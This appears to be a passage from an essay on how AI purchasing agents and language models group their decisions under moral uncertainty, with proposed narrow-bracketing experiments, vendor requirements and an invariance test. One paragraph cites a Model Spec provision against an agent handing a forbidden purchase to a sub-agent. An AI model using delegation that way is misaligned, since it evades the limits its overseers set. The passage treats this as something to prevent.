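Developers of large language models guide them mainly through written principles and training, without a formula for combining moral theories. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* suggests that Claude, the company's model, imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response policy would be best overall. It also warns that because copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

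Whether advice to think about policies changes what an agent does depends on its decision rule. Suppose a thousand people send the same request. A helpful answer is worth 1 point to each of 999 of them, and the last will use it to do 5,000 points of harm. The policy of answering scores 999 − 5,000 = −4,001. An agent using MEC would refuse even if it considered only one sender, because the expected score of answering is 0.999 − 5, or about −4. An agent that ignored any chance below 1 per cent would answer each sender, because the chance of harm from each is only 0.1 per cent. Thinking about the policy would correct this, because harm is certain if the agent answers all thousand.

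The constitution uses a narrower boundary for its absolute prohibitions, which restrict what Claude itself does now. Claude should respect them even if doing so would predictably lead to retraining that makes it break one later. Tarsney defends this act-by-act reading of prohibitions. Under the constitution, Claude therefore evaluates a policy over all likely senders when it weighs harms and benefits, but a single act when it applies the strictest rules.

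*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuning language models, expresses policy thinking as a formula. The agent maximises a weighted sum of two payoffs: its own, given what it expects the other player to do, and the payoff it would get if both players adopted its strategy. Raising the weight w on the second payoff moves the agent from deciding for one copy towards deciding for both. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the agent expects cooperation, the weighted sum is 3 for cooperating and 5(1 − w) + w for defecting, so it cooperates when w is above one half. If it expects defection, it cooperates when w is above one third.

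OpenAI relies more on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. They should instead follow a chain of command that runs from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how they should behave, to developers and users. Whoever assigns a task therefore has much influence over where the decision boundary falls.

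OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a version meant to help models use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and a new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that models shouldn't overgeneralise from this history or let it override the details of a request.

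Mowshowitz also notes a new provision against using delegation to get around restrictions. It would bar the purchasing agent from handing a forbidden purchase to a sub-agent. The agent would need a different provision to make it add up permitted harms across sub-agents, such as when many small price cuts fall on the same dairy farmer. Written guidance also has limited force, since OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

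### Testing language models for narrow bracketing

There seem to be no published experiments on whether language models bracket narrowly in the way people do. The tests used on people would need new numbers and settings, because models have probably read about the famous pairs of gambles. Today's models can also easily add up two gambles on one page, so it would be more revealing to compare what a model chooses when it makes both choices in one prompt with what it chooses when it makes each in a separate call, with both choices described in every call.

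Ellis and Freeman's design, which repeats one part of a decision while changing the other, would work well for testing AI models. The experimenter could give the model an explicit goal, such as making two strangers' total payments equal and as high as possible, so that there is a correct answer. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the experimenter needs to repeat each version of the decision enough times to distinguish a real change from noise.

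A second template comes from *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (2021), which asked people how much pay they would need for extra work. Some already had required work, and the experiment described the extra work to them either narrowly, as an addition, or broadly, as part of a larger total. In one scenario, people wanted $2.07 on average under the narrow description and $2.88 under the broad one. A third group faced the same extra work without any required work. The results were consistent with narrow bracketing, which predicts that people ignore the required work, but not with broad bracketing.

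A moral version could ask a purchasing agent how large a saving would justify asking a supplier's driver to make two more night deliveries in a week:

- **Low:** the driver has no other night deliveries.
- **Narrow:** the driver already has three, and the question concerns two more.
- **Broad:** the driver already has three, and the question compares a total of three with a total of five.

An agent that considers the driver's whole week should give the same answer in the last two conditions, while a narrow bracketer should give the same answer in the first two. If the agent thinks each night is equally bad regardless of the total, all three answers will match and the test can't distinguish the two kinds of agent. The experimenter should first check that the agent thinks five nights are more than five times as bad as one.

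### Requirements for a defensible boundary

Even without such experiments, the failures described so far suggest six requirements for a vendor.

The vendor should first state which actions the agent evaluates together, when it starts afresh, and who may change these rules. Otherwise a product catalogue, a summary or a software upgrade can move the decision boundary without anyone noticing. The boundary is easy to write down, but keeping to it makes the agent less flexible if it discovers halfway through a task that two orders interact. Publishing the boundary also helps people who want to exploit the agent, because they can spread harmful offers across it.

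If the agent compares how much is at stake under different moral theories, the vendor needs a scale fixed outside the episode. Otherwise, the exchange rate between welfare and cost can change with each set of options, and a doomsday option in one task can alter choices in another. But someone must choose the rate and defend it, and a bad rate will affect every decision. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise systems that always rank one value above another, because a promise may matter less than a person's welfare in one situation and more in the next. A fixed exchange rate is less rigid than a fixed ranking, since a large stake under one theory can still outweigh a small one under another.

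Agents that bargain or use vote budgets also need a record of past concessions. Without one, an agent can decide against a theory on milk and then do so again on eggs. The record takes up storage, and because it reveals a client's buying habits, it should normally stay within that client's account. It can also create bad incentives. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that under Nash voting, a theory's learner might steer the agent into situations where the stakes are high for other theories, so that they use up their budgets. An agent using MEC on a fixed scale doesn't need this record if its choices are separable.

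An agent should check each act against its prohibitions and total the harms over its whole stream of actions. Checking each act prevents a good total from excusing a lie, and the total catches risks that are individually small. The total should include the expected number of wrongs as well as the chance of any wrong, or the agent will miss risks that all its orders share. False alarms are a serious drawback. If the check wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 33 per cent of harmless forty-step tasks (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Totals across copies of the agent require a shared ledger, and a person must be available when the limit would forbid every option.

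Ecoffet and Lehman showed that designers can change an agent's credences without retraining it if they train it under many different credences from the start. Designers should also have a rule for what happens to unfinished plans and saved votes when credences change. One simple rule would apply the new credences to every option at once and reduce each theory's saved votes in proportion to its loss of credence. A theory that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 with twenty votes saved would keep four. This prevents both the robot's mismatched comparison and control by a view the agent has mostly abandoned. The drawback is that earlier bargains between theories become less reliable, so some trades that would have benefited all of the theories stop being worthwhile.

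Finally, when choices are split among sub-agents, a manager agent or a person needs to oversee the combined plan, the shared budget and the totals. Otherwise two sub-agents may each order from the cheaper coffee cooperative when the orders should have been split between cooperatives. This oversight slows the work because sub-agents must wait for approval, and ten sub-agents form 45 pairs whose choices might interact. The vendor can reduce the delay by requiring approval only for choices that share a budget, affect the same people or form part of a bargain. Someone at the vendor or the client must still be accountable for the result, because a manager agent doesn't give the people affected anyone to complain to.

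### An invariance test

A vendor can check much of this by giving an agent one stream of choices under several divisions. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the choices, facts, theories, credences and scores.
2. Run the stream with each choice alone, with several groupings, and as a single decision. Repeat it with the context cleared between choices and with the choices split among sub-agents.
3. Repeat each division often enough to measure how much the agent varies when nothing has changed.
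4. Count the actions that differ from those under the stated boundary, beyond that ordinary variation.
5. Add up each theory's score for the whole stream, and check whether another available plan would have been better on every theory.

In the first set of runs, the agent should have the same information under every division, including what choices are coming. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether an action changed because of the division or because the agent had less information. In a second set, the tester can withhold information about later choices, since agents often don't have it in real work.

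In this worked example, each of the broker's contracts loses 4 points instead of 3 on the theory that opposes it, and still gains 1 point on each of the other two. The three theories are equally credible, and the agent equalises their ranges within each decision. The stated boundary puts all three contracts in one decision.

| Division | Contracts signed | Changed actions | Totals on the three theories | Dominated? |
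|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract alone | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −2, −2, −2 | Yes, by 2 points on every theory |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 3 | 1 | −4, 1, 1 | No |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, −4 | No |
| All three together | None | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No |

The two measures detect different problems. No plan in the middle rows is dominated, but the division determines under which theory the result is a loss. An agent using MEC with the scores unchanged would refuse every contract under every division, and it would pass both measures.

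Choosing a dominated plan under the stated boundary should count as a failure. A change in the agent's actions needs an explanation, but it may be justified. A bargaining agent should act differently when it can decide on more choices together, because more trades between moral theories are then possible. But if its actions change when a tester only renames the products or reorders the catalogue, the vendor has learned that the agent is dividing its choices in a way nobody chose.

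The test is only as good as the theories' scores. For a purchasing agent, the vendor could write these down in advance. For a language model with no explicit scores, the tester would have to supply them, and the model's answers might reasonably differ from them. The number of possible divisions grows quickly with the number of choices. Four choices can be grouped in 15 ways and ten choices in 115,975, so a tester must use a sample that includes the divisions the software actually produces. Testing ten divisions twenty times each would mean running the whole stream two hundred times. The vendor would need to repeat the test after any upgrade that changed the agent's memory, planning or delegation.
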